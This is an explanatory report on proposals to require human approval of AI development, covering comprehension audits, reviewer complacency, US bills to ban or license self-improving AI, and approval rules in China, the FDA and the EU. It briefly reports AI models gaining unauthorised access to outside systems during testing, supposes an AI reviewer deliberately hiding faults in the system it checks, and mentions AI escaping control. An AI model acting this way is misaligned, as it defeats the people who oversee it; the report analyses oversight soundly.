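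Auditors would examine only a sample of the work. If a share *f* of a company's work would fail, the number of randomly chosen audits needed to find at least one failure with probability *p* is:

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *f*), rounded up.

Auditors would need 17 audits for a 99% chance of finding a failure if a quarter of the work would fail, but 90 if only 5% would. Audits are therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding, but poor at catching a single dangerous change. If a company completed 1,000 pieces of work and auditors chose 22 at random, each piece would have a 2.2% chance of being audited. Audits could not replace a rule that humans approve each step, but they could support it by testing whether the approvals are meaningful.

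Nobody had tried these audits at an AI company when Bodkin and colleagues published the proposal. They suggest starting with a pilot in which a failure would not stop any work.

### Where assistance becomes self-improvement

One objection is that no sharp line separates an AI system that assists researchers from one that improves itself. An AI agent that corrects a spelling mistake in training code is assisting, and one that designs and trains its own successor is improving itself, but most work falls in between. Bodkin and colleagues cite statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI already writes at least 75% of their new code. The companies would need a huge number of approvals if every such change counted as self-improvement, but if the rule covered only fully autonomous research, a company could avoid it by keeping one person nominally involved.

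More precise definitions create a different problem. One researcher told Field and colleagues that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of runaway progress. A limit based on a benchmark score, for instance, might miss a dangerous system that scores poorly on it.

Comprehension audits require the people in charge to understand each important change, whether AI wrote all, some or none of it, so nobody has to measure the AI's share. This works well inside a company, which can decide for itself which changes are important. A law or treaty would still have to define them, and a company facing a penalty would have a reason to argue that its changes fell outside the definition.

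### Approval by habit

Reviewers who see hundreds of changes, almost all of them harmless, may start approving them automatically. There is some evidence that reviews are becoming less thorough. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Among changes with no sign of AI use, about 80% were still reviewed by someone other than whoever wrote the change, a similar share to early 2024. But by June 2026, reviewers were writing comments per thousand lines at 46% of the early-2024 rate on those changes, and at 36% of that rate on changes with signs of AI use.

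The fall in review comments per line may be due to the growth in code rather than less effort from reviewers. The typical regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code as in early 2024. If reviewers had written the same number of comments as before, the rate per line would have fallen to about 35% of its earlier level (1 ÷ 2.83), which is close to the observed fall. The two figures cover different groups, so the match may be a coincidence, but it fits reviewers giving about the same total attention to far more code. Open-source projects may also differ from frontier AI companies, and a reviewer can understand a change without commenting on it.

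Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, says he "barely" looks at raw code any more. Anthropic reports that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Anthropic's definition of "leads" requires a human to supervise the work and approve the outputs, but not to understand them. AI use may also weaken the skills that reviewers need. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, programmers who learned a new software library with AI help understood it less well than those who learned it without.

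Supporters of audits reply that people check more carefully when they expect to answer for their decisions. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Mosier and others, in which people who felt accountable checked more and were less inclined to trust automation blindly. It is reasonable to expect a similar effect in AI research, but only a trial can show how large it would be or how long it would last.

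A company could measure how carefully its reviewers check changes by planting faulty ones and counting how many they catch. Another option is to ask for fewer approvals, such as one before each model is used internally, but by then the AI-written changes are already part of the model.

### Scarce experts and AI reviewers

Comprehension audits need people who could do the research themselves but do not work for the company they are checking. Few such people exist, and AI companies can usually pay them more than an auditing firm or a public agency can. The proposed pilot would occupy two auditors full-time for about three months and produce roughly 22 audits. The auditors would also depend on the company's cooperation, which could make them reluctant to fail it.

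Sampling reduces the number of auditors needed, and two of the largest companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, committed in September 2026 to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Neither commitment includes testing whether staff understand their work, but the evaluators would have much of the access needed for such tests.

Hyperdimensional argues for private verification bodies under federal oversight, because governments struggle to recruit experts. The essay opposes detailed government safety standards for now, arguing that officials could easily make safety worse. It acknowledges that the industry could capture private verifiers, or that their checks could become a formality. In that case, auditors would be approving steps by habit instead of the company.

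Others argue that AI should do much of the reviewing. An AI reviewer can read every line of every change and doesn't get tired. According to Hyperdimensional, probably no verification body could do its job without using AI extensively. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) make the related proposal that developers build AI systems that are good at doing research with people, rather than systems that improve themselves. They expect this to be safer and easier to achieve.

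The main reply is that an AI reviewer might have the same faults as the system it checks, or might deliberately fail to report them. Clymer and colleagues would therefore accept AI judgements of safety evidence only if there were strong grounds for trusting the AI. Bodkin and colleagues allow auditors to prepare with AI but require them to base their grades on their own understanding.

The case for AI reviewers is strong against requiring people to read everything, but much weaker against requiring them to understand what they approve. In the training example, an AI reviewer could sort the 20,000 deleted examples by type almost instantly and report how many concerned honesty. A person could then check a few of them and decide whether the loss was acceptable. But the person may stop checking once the AI reviewer has been right often enough.

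### What AI researchers think

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. They report that 20 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Bodkin and colleagues instead cite a chart in the same paper, in which 14 ranked it as a serious or primary risk. The interviewers invited 182 people and did not choose them at random, so the results are better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common each view is.

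The researchers were concerned about the risk but divided over whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw practical problems. One researcher at a frontier company said it would be "a nightmare" to verify that developers were following the rules. Another researcher said a line drawn too early could hold back useful work, while one drawn too late would be useless. A third, formerly at a frontier company, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because a simple rule is crude but hard to manipulate.

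Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that 16 of the 25 researchers expressed some doubt that improvements would be self-reinforcing. For those who doubt it, requiring approval for every step would impose a definite burden to prevent a danger that might not arise.

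Of the 20 people who gave a clear view on what companies would do with models capable of AI research, ten expected companies to keep them for internal use and four expected public release. If those ten are right, human approval required only before release would not cover the models that matter most for recursive self-improvement.

Almost all the researchers favoured more transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Reporting is a weaker measure than human approval, because a company could report a dangerous step and still take it, but it is easier to introduce. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to document how they assess catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, although Hyperdimensional points out that the law includes no proactive checks on whether they follow their own plans.

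## Bills in Congress that would require permission to develop or release AI

American companies do not need federal permission to train or release a frontier model, but several proposals in Congress would change that. The most far-reaching is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. It has not left committee, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide).

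### What the Sanders–Casar bill would ban or pause

The bill would ban some AI systems and pause work on others until a new federal department could review them. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the ban on superintelligence and the pause. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, 2026), a critical opinion article, quotes the clauses on "precursor" traits.

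| Kind of AI | Definition | Effect of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial superintelligence | Beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Permanent ban |
| AI with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" | Has a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, such as the capacity to automate AI research | Ban |
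| Advanced AI | Took at least 10^25 operations to train | Immediate pause, then federal approval |

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and 10^25 is ten trillion trillion of them. A large data centre can reach that number quickly. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would need:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 10,000) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days.

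With 100,000 chips, it would take about three days.

The threshold is based on how much computing is used to train a model, not on what the model can do. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that takes 8 × 10^25 operations to train in 2026 would take 10^25 in 2029. By 2030, a company could train an equally capable model without reaching the threshold. The ban on precursor traits would partly close this gap because it depends on what a system can do.

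The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. The 3 September definition covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The later version requires a system to exceed human abilities in most domains or tasks, so one that only matched them would no longer meet that part of the definition.

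The pause has no end date and would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could prolong it by leaving posts empty, but a president who opposed the pause would have a reason to fill them quickly and issue weak rules.

### What the new department would approve

After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a federal charter. Companies would also have to submit a plan to the department before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A board of scientific advisers would help the department write the rules. The bill's effect would depend largely on whether those rules required officials to approve a model that passed the tests or let them refuse it anyway.

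Even after approving a model, the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

Final approval applies to public release, so a company could apparently use a new model internally before receiving it. The ban on precursor traits would limit this because it also covers internal use.

Sanders's office justified the bill partly by recent incidents in which AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. All these incidents happened during testing, so requiring permission only for release would not have prevented them. Rules on development and test environments would be more relevant.

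Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". A specialised medical model could fall outside the pause if it were trained with less computing than the bill's threshold. But the threshold does not depend on a model's purpose, so the pause would stop work on a large general-purpose model even if medical researchers planned to use it.

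### How the bill treats AI that develops AI

The first precursor trait on the bill's list is an AI system's capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include its capacity to hack into computers, deceive people, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and modify its own functions. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of the listed traits.

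Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a system with the capacity to automate AI research would be illegal even if humans approved its use. This is stricter than the red line that scientists agreed on in Beijing in 2024, which allows AI to improve itself if people explicitly approve and assist. A company might have to remove that capacity, and the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Removing this one could be difficult, because an AI system uses many of the same skills to write ordinary software and to write the code for training another model.

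Reason argues that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies already use, citing the sponsors' own statement that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development strengthens the argument.

The bill's wording supports Reason's interpretation, but Casar has also described the aim more narrowly, saying the bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. If a court read "automate" that way, a system that still needed researchers to direct and check its work might be legal. The term "recursive self-improvement" would not settle the matter, because the bill uses it only once and does not define it.

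The phrase "greatly accelerate" is just as uncertain. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If AI accounts for between half and all of the increase, the models are improving roughly 1.3 to 2 times as fast as they would without it. A doubling would probably count as a great acceleration, but a gain of a third is more debatable.

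### The penalties

Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Legal action could force a company to dissolve permanently, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation.

The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so a company could build a banned system without intending to. Its managers could then face prosecution if they had ignored warning signs.

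The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is weak in one respect, since nobody builds a nuclear weapon by accident while working on something else. But supporters can reply that this is why the penalties need to cover recklessness. If only intentional violations were crimes, a company could protect itself by not looking closely at what its models might become able to do.

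### Narrower proposals and the voluntary review

The proposals differ most in when they would require permission. Of the measures below, only the June 2026 executive order is in force, and it is voluntary.

| Measure | Before training | Before AI improves AI | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Company charter and development plan | Banned outright | Department's approval |
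| Human Control Over AI Act | Licence | Banned until an agency approves | Licence |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No permission | No permission | No permission, but a power to halt systems |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | No permission | Measurement only | No permission |
| June 2026 executive order | No permission | No permission | Voluntary sharing with the government |

Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act is the closest to the Sanders–Casar bill. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that Khanna shared a summary with CNBC in late September, when he was still planning to introduce the bill. The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would end once federal safeguards existed and an agency had approved the activity. Khanna's plan is closer to the Beijing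 red line because it would allow self-improvement with permission.

The agency would license both training and deployment. Independent auditors inside every frontier company would report directly to the agency, and they could see how the company used its models internally, which a review just before release might miss. The agency would also set standards for isolated test environments and shutdown controls, which matter for incidents during testing.

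Khanna would also require AI companies to have extensive liability insurance before releasing models. This could add a second, private approval, because a company that no insurer would cover could not release its model. Employees would face criminal penalties for disabling safeguards or knowingly deploying an unauthorised system.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government halt an AI system but would not require companies to get approval before developing or releasing one. It would delay only companies whose systems were halted, but officials would have to learn of a danger in time to act. That could be difficult if a company were still using the system only internally.

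The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would measure how AI is being used to improve AI, including work done without human review, but would not restrict what companies do. Congress could still use the measurements to write a stricter law, for example to decide how much acceleration a term such as "greatly" should cover.

President Trump's June 2026 executive order created a voluntary process for frontier developers to share models with the government before public release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Officials can learn about a model this way and may find faults the company missed. But a company can decline to take part, and it may already be using the model internally.

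Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), that would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. If Congress passed that provision without a federal approval rule, no American government could require permission to train a model during those years.

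The draft includes federal rules on frontier AI. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incidents and "independent verification organizations". The case for a single national rule is that companies would not have to follow different development rules in different states, but under the draft's ban, states could not act if the federal rules turned out to be too weak.

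### Would approval hand the lead to China?

The main objection to requiring permission is that foreign companies would not have to wait for it. Trump presents AI as a race in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and says the United States leads China "by a lot". On this view, even a sensible safety rule could be dangerous if it let China build superintelligence first.

A large lead makes a short delay less risky, but the risk also depends on whether the delay recurs. Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead and a development cycle takes six months in both countries. If approval adds one month to every American cycle, the lead lasts for 12 cycles, or seven years. A 12-month pause would use up the whole lead. The objection is therefore much stronger against the open-ended pause in the Sanders–Casar bill than against a quick review of each model.

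Banning AI that automates AI research could also cause the United States to lose its lead over China. If such AI makes progress 1.3 to 2 times as fast, and only American companies give it up, Chinese companies could close a 12-month gap in one to three years. This rough calculation uses METR's estimate for one company and assumes that Chinese companies would benefit just as much. The difficulty for supporters of a ban is that a larger speedup strengthens the safety case for controlling such AI but also increases how much a country loses by acting alone.

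Supporters mainly respond by seeking a treaty. The Sanders–Casar bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, and would make export controls part of American policy. Khanna's plan also combines agreements with targeted export controls. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

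The American pause would start immediately, while an agreement could take years. Opponents can argue that the United States would lose bargaining power by stopping first, because China would gain time during the negotiations. Supporters can reply that China has little reason to trust a country that asks others to stop while its own companies continue.

A treaty would also need a way to check that both sides were complying. Khanna has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, wants a deal that is "enforceable" and "verifiable", though he favours "a more measured approach" than the Sanders–Casar bill. Inspectors could find large data centres, but they would find it much harder to check whether AI was doing the research inside them, because the same chips can serve customers or run experiments.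 They might need access to each company's records and staff, and both governments could resist that on security grounds.

The other reply is that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding AI that nobody can control. If a superintelligent system escaped its developers' control, the country that built it would not have won anything. Sanders has urged Trump to work with China's president, Xi Jinping, on limits that include a ban on superintelligence. The Beijing statement shows that some leading Chinese and Western scientists agree about the danger, but it does not bind either government. A government that considers loss of control unlikely may still prefer to race.

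### Prospects after the November elections

The Sanders–Casar bill and S. 4214, the data-centre moratorium bill, will both expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill said it should be a top priority if Democrats won back Congress, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Democrats have since won both chambers, so the bill's supporters will have more influence over which bills get hearings and votes.

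Supporters of a broad approval law still lack the votes to overcome a Republican filibuster in the Senate or a presidential veto, the same obstacles that face the data-centre moratorium. Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence" and not rein it in, so such a law will probably have to wait for the next president.

In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" covering only recursive self-improvement. He told a podcast that it would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican support. The bill would avoid the fight over a new Cabinet department, but it would have to define recursive self-improvement, which his current bill does not. Casar said the restriction should last until there is "better control" of the situation, so the bill would also have to give someone the power to decide when that condition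 had been met.

There is some sign of agreement across party lines. In September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, have both opposed data centres. But people who agree on data centres or on more oversight may not agree that AI development should require a licence.

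Employees of leading AI companies, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. He urged the industry to change course but did not endorse a particular bill.

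Wang's warning led Representative Yassamin Ansari to call for a pause on advanced AI development, saying that action "can't wait until 2027", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Geoffrey Hinton has said Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. If he is right, a law that has to wait for the next president would come too late. Possible 2028 candidates are already presenting AI plans, including Maryland's Democratic governor, Wes Moore, who announced his in September.

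## Approval rules already in force for medical devices, in China and in the European Union

Some AI products already need a regulator's approval before they reach the public. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise most medical devices that use AI. In China, companies must complete a government filing before they offer generative AI to the public. The European Union has passed a law that requires some AI systems to be reassessed after major changes, but that requirement does not apply until December 2027.

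### When an AI medical device needs new clearance

Most AI devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, for which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Of the 1,247 devices on an earlier FDA list, 1,195 (96%) took this route, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval.

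Clearance covers the version the FDA reviewed. The maker generally needs a new submission before changing the device significantly, as McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. For a device cleared through 510(k), federal regulations require a new submission if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or would be a major change to its intended use. The maker decides whether a change meets this test. Retraining the model that reads a patient's scans often requires new clearance, while correcting a spelling mistake in a menu does not.

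A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve future updates together with the original device. The agency proposed the idea in 2019, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The maker has to describe its planned changes, explain how it will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks.

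If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release the updates it covers without a new application for each, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Any other significant change still needs a new application.

### One update with and without a plan

Fibresolve is a program that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised the program through the De Novo route, together with a plan for later changes to it. The maker later retrained the program and released the new version under that plan, according to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*.

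The plan required the maker to use each patient's data in no more than one of the sets for training, tuning and final testing. The update had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease it identifies) and specificity (the share of people without the disease it correctly clears). The maker also had to show that the update was no worse than the old version for particular groups of patients. Once the update passed, the maker could release it without waiting for the FDA to review the results.

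Without a plan, the maker would have done much the same retraining and testing, then probably submitted a new 510(k) and waited. Under its agreement with the industry for 2023 to 2027, the FDA aims to decide 95% of 510(k) applications within 90 days, not counting time the maker spends answering questions. Including that time, its target average is 112 days. These are targets rather than measured times for AI devices, but at 112 days per application, a maker that released three covered updates would avoid about 336 days of waiting, plus the work of preparing three applications.

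The plan helps only if the maker knows in advance what it will want to change. It would not help if the maker wanted Fibresolve to diagnose a different lung disease, because that would change the intended use.

### How many devices have a plan

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports that the total was 1,451 at the end of 2025 and that the latest decision on the new list dates from 29 June, which implies about 163 authorisations in the first half of 2026. The FDA warns that the list is incomplete.

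Few makers have used change plans so far. Of 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had one, and 15 of those were in radiology, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The share for that year could be different, because FDA Law Blog counts 253 AI devices authorised in 2024. The share of new devices with a plan may also have risen since, because the FDA did not finish its guidance until December 2024 and earlier applicants had only a draft.

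Change plans would be harder to apply to frontier models. Fibresolve does one job, so its maker can state in advance what a good update looks like. A new frontier model is often built to do things the old one could not, and these are hard to list in advance. The FDA has little experience with this problem. According to The Medical Futurist, as of September 2026 the agency had not authorised any device that uses generative AI.

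FDA clearance also applies to devices that a company sells, not to each version it makes in the laboratory. The maker of Fibresolve can retrain its model every day, as long as it doesn't put the unapproved versions on the market.

### What China requires before launch

China regulates generative AI through interim rules that took effect in August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, for any public service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general-purpose chatbots. The filing (*bei'an*, "putting on record") works like an approval because the public can use a service only after the regulator has accepted it, according to Sostav's *Apple получила разрешение на запуск Apple Intelligence на iPhone в Китае*.

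The company first tests its own service. The national standard for these tests, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It builds on a 2024 technical document that requires the company to write at least 2,000 test questions and put at least 1,000 of them to the model. Under that document, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

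The tests mostly check the model's output for discrimination, infringement of other people's rights and, above all, political content, since the interim rules require services to respect "core socialist values". A model could pass them and still be good at breaking into computer systems, so the number of completed filings does not measure safety from the dangers that American approval bills are meant to address.

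The company then files its results and other documents through the provincial office of the CAC. An app that only calls a model already on file follows a simpler procedure and registers with the local office. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？* notes that the model's filing does not exempt the app. Both kinds of service must display the name and number of the model they use.

The interim rules do not cover internal use, so a company can develop a model and give it to its own staff without filing, provided it does not offer the service to the public in China. It is less clear whether the rules cover services sold only to other businesses, because they do not define "the public" and lawyers disagree about whether it includes business customers, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026).

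The government enforces the filing requirement. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against misuse of AI, with missing filings among its first targets. The first phase dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents that broke various rules, but Mondaq does not report how many lacked a filing.

### What an update triggers

Chinese rules set no fixed point at which an updated model needs a new filing. According to Mondaq, writing new prompts for a filed model or connecting it to a company's documents does not normally require one. If a company retrains someone else's filed model so heavily that it becomes an independent service, the company may need to make its own filing. Relevant factors include whether the model's weights changed, whether it gained substantially different abilities and who controls it.

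Under the 2024 technical document, developers should have a process for repeating the security assessment themselves after an important update to their own filed models. This is closer to a company sign-off than to a new government approval.

Official figures suggest that updates rarely lead to a changed filing. In September and October 2026, companies completed 133 new filings, but only one existing filing changed, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). More than 1,100 services were already on file, and developers must have updated many more than one of them. Some may have filed a major new version as a new service, which would not be visible in the totals.

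### Whether filing slows Chinese releases

The number of completed filings has grown every year. The 2023 and 2024 totals come from Cui (2025), in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, the 2025 total from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the latest from the Cyberspace Administration of China:

| Date | Services on file | Average new filings a month since the previous date |
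|---|---:|---:|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 20 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 37 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 50 |

Local offices had also registered 955 apps that use filed models. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that these totals count services, not models or companies. The totals also leave out applications that failed or that companies withdrew, so they do not give a pass rate.

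The wait seems to be getting shorter. In February 2026, Beijing's city government said it had cut the average filing time from four months to two by giving companies individual guidance (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Beijing had 216 models on file by then, more than any other city or province. The city was reporting on its own performance, and filing may be slower elsewhere.

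Apple had to wait much longer. It began submitting parts of Apple Intelligence, its AI service, in early 2025, and China suspended the review that June, according to Sostav. Approval came in July 2026, as Tate (2026) reports in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*. The process took about 18 months, nine times the Beijing average, even though Apple had Chinese partners, Alibaba and Baidu. Most foreign models, including those of OpenAI and Google, are not officially available in China. The filing system clearly burdens foreign companies, but this may have more to do with politics than with the time needed to test a model.

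The public data show no delay for Chinese companies. They complete more than two filings a day, and while they wait they can keep training models and using them internally. The rule could still delay each launch by a month or two without this appearing in the figures, because nobody knows when the companies would have launched without it. Comparing Chinese and American release dates would not isolate the rule's effect, because Chinese developers are also short of advanced chips.

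China may soon add a check on AI exports. UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* reports that on 16 October 2026 the government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, which are not yet in force. World Journal's *中國兩大AI模型完成登記 開放海外授權* reports that companies could still serve foreign customers online without permission, and that the commerce ministry says it would clear most open-source releases as soon as the developer reports them. State media say DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and then published models under this procedure, but the government has an interest in showing that it is quick.

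### Three separate duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, but its requirements take effect on different dates. In May 2026 EU negotiators reached a provisional deal to amend it, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (May 2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July and postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI. High-risk AI includes systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at school, as well as AI that performs safety functions in some regulated products.

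Three of the Act's duties are easy to confuse:

| Duty | What it requires | Does an outside body have to approve? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | People must be able to monitor, override and stop a high-risk system in use | No | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Reassessment | The provider must repeat its assessment after a substantial modification | For some systems only | December 2027 or August 2028 |
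| General-purpose model duties | Developers must document their models and, for the most powerful, assess and reduce serious risks | No | August 2025 |

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Human oversight concerns individual uses of a finished system. If software ranks job applicants, a recruiter must be able to understand its limits, ignore its ranking and switch it off. The employer must assign this oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority. The recruiter does not have to approve the next version of the software, so this duty is very different from a human sign-off on a development cycle.

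The Act's rules on reassessment are closer to the FDA's approach. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or any change to the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider described in the original assessment do not count as substantial.

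A company that retrains its hiring software every month on recent applications needs no new assessment if it described the retraining and its limits in the original one. It does need a new assessment if it starts selling the software as a tool for choosing whom to dismiss, because the purpose has changed. The company can usually do either assessment itself. An independent body has to assess only some systems, such as certain biometric ones and products that already need outside certification. The European exception resembles an American change plan, except that no authority has to approve the plan for most stand-alone systems.

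Frontier models come under the separate rules for general-purpose AI. Their developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it poses, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

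The Sanders–Casar bill in Congress uses the same threshold of 10^25 operations, but it would make developers stop and wait for permission. In the EU they can keep training and release the model without a licence. The Commission can intervene afterwards, for example by ordering a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to impose fines. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

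### California and New York require disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model when they release it. The state does not have to approve either document.

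SB 53 partly covers how a company uses its models internally. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer reviews risks when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. The developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. It must follow its own framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework says a named executive must approve internal use, California can therefore fine the company for skipping that step. But the company chooses whether to include such a rule, and it can change the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

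New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). As amended, it largely follows California's SB 53 in requiring developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. Developers must generally report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Both laws give the state information about frontier models but no power to license them.

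### Internal versions of frontier models

No law in force in the United States, China or the EU appears to require a public authority to approve each internal version of a frontier model. The EU's AI Act expressly exempts most research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Other countries and states keep adding laws, so this could change. In July 2026, Illinois adopted an AI safety law and Russia's lower house passed an AI bill, according to Merits & Tree's July 2026 issue.

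The closest existing rule to human approval of AI development is probably China's system of ethics reviews for AI research. The industry ministry and nine other agencies issued the rules on a trial basis in April 2026. Institutions mainly review their own work, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. An ethics committee or an outside service centre considers whether the research has scientific and social value and whether its risks are reasonable, according to the text published by GMT8 Press.

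Three kinds of research also need a second review by experts whom a local or national authority appoints, according to China Electronics News:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilise the public or shape its opinions
- highly autonomous decision systems for uses that involve safety or health risks.

A general-purpose chatbot could count as a system that shapes opinion, so its developer might need this review while still working on the model. The experts must respond within 30 days, and the committee then makes the final decision based on their opinion. Afterwards, the committee must check on the project, usually at least every six months, and a major change in ethical risk requires a new review.

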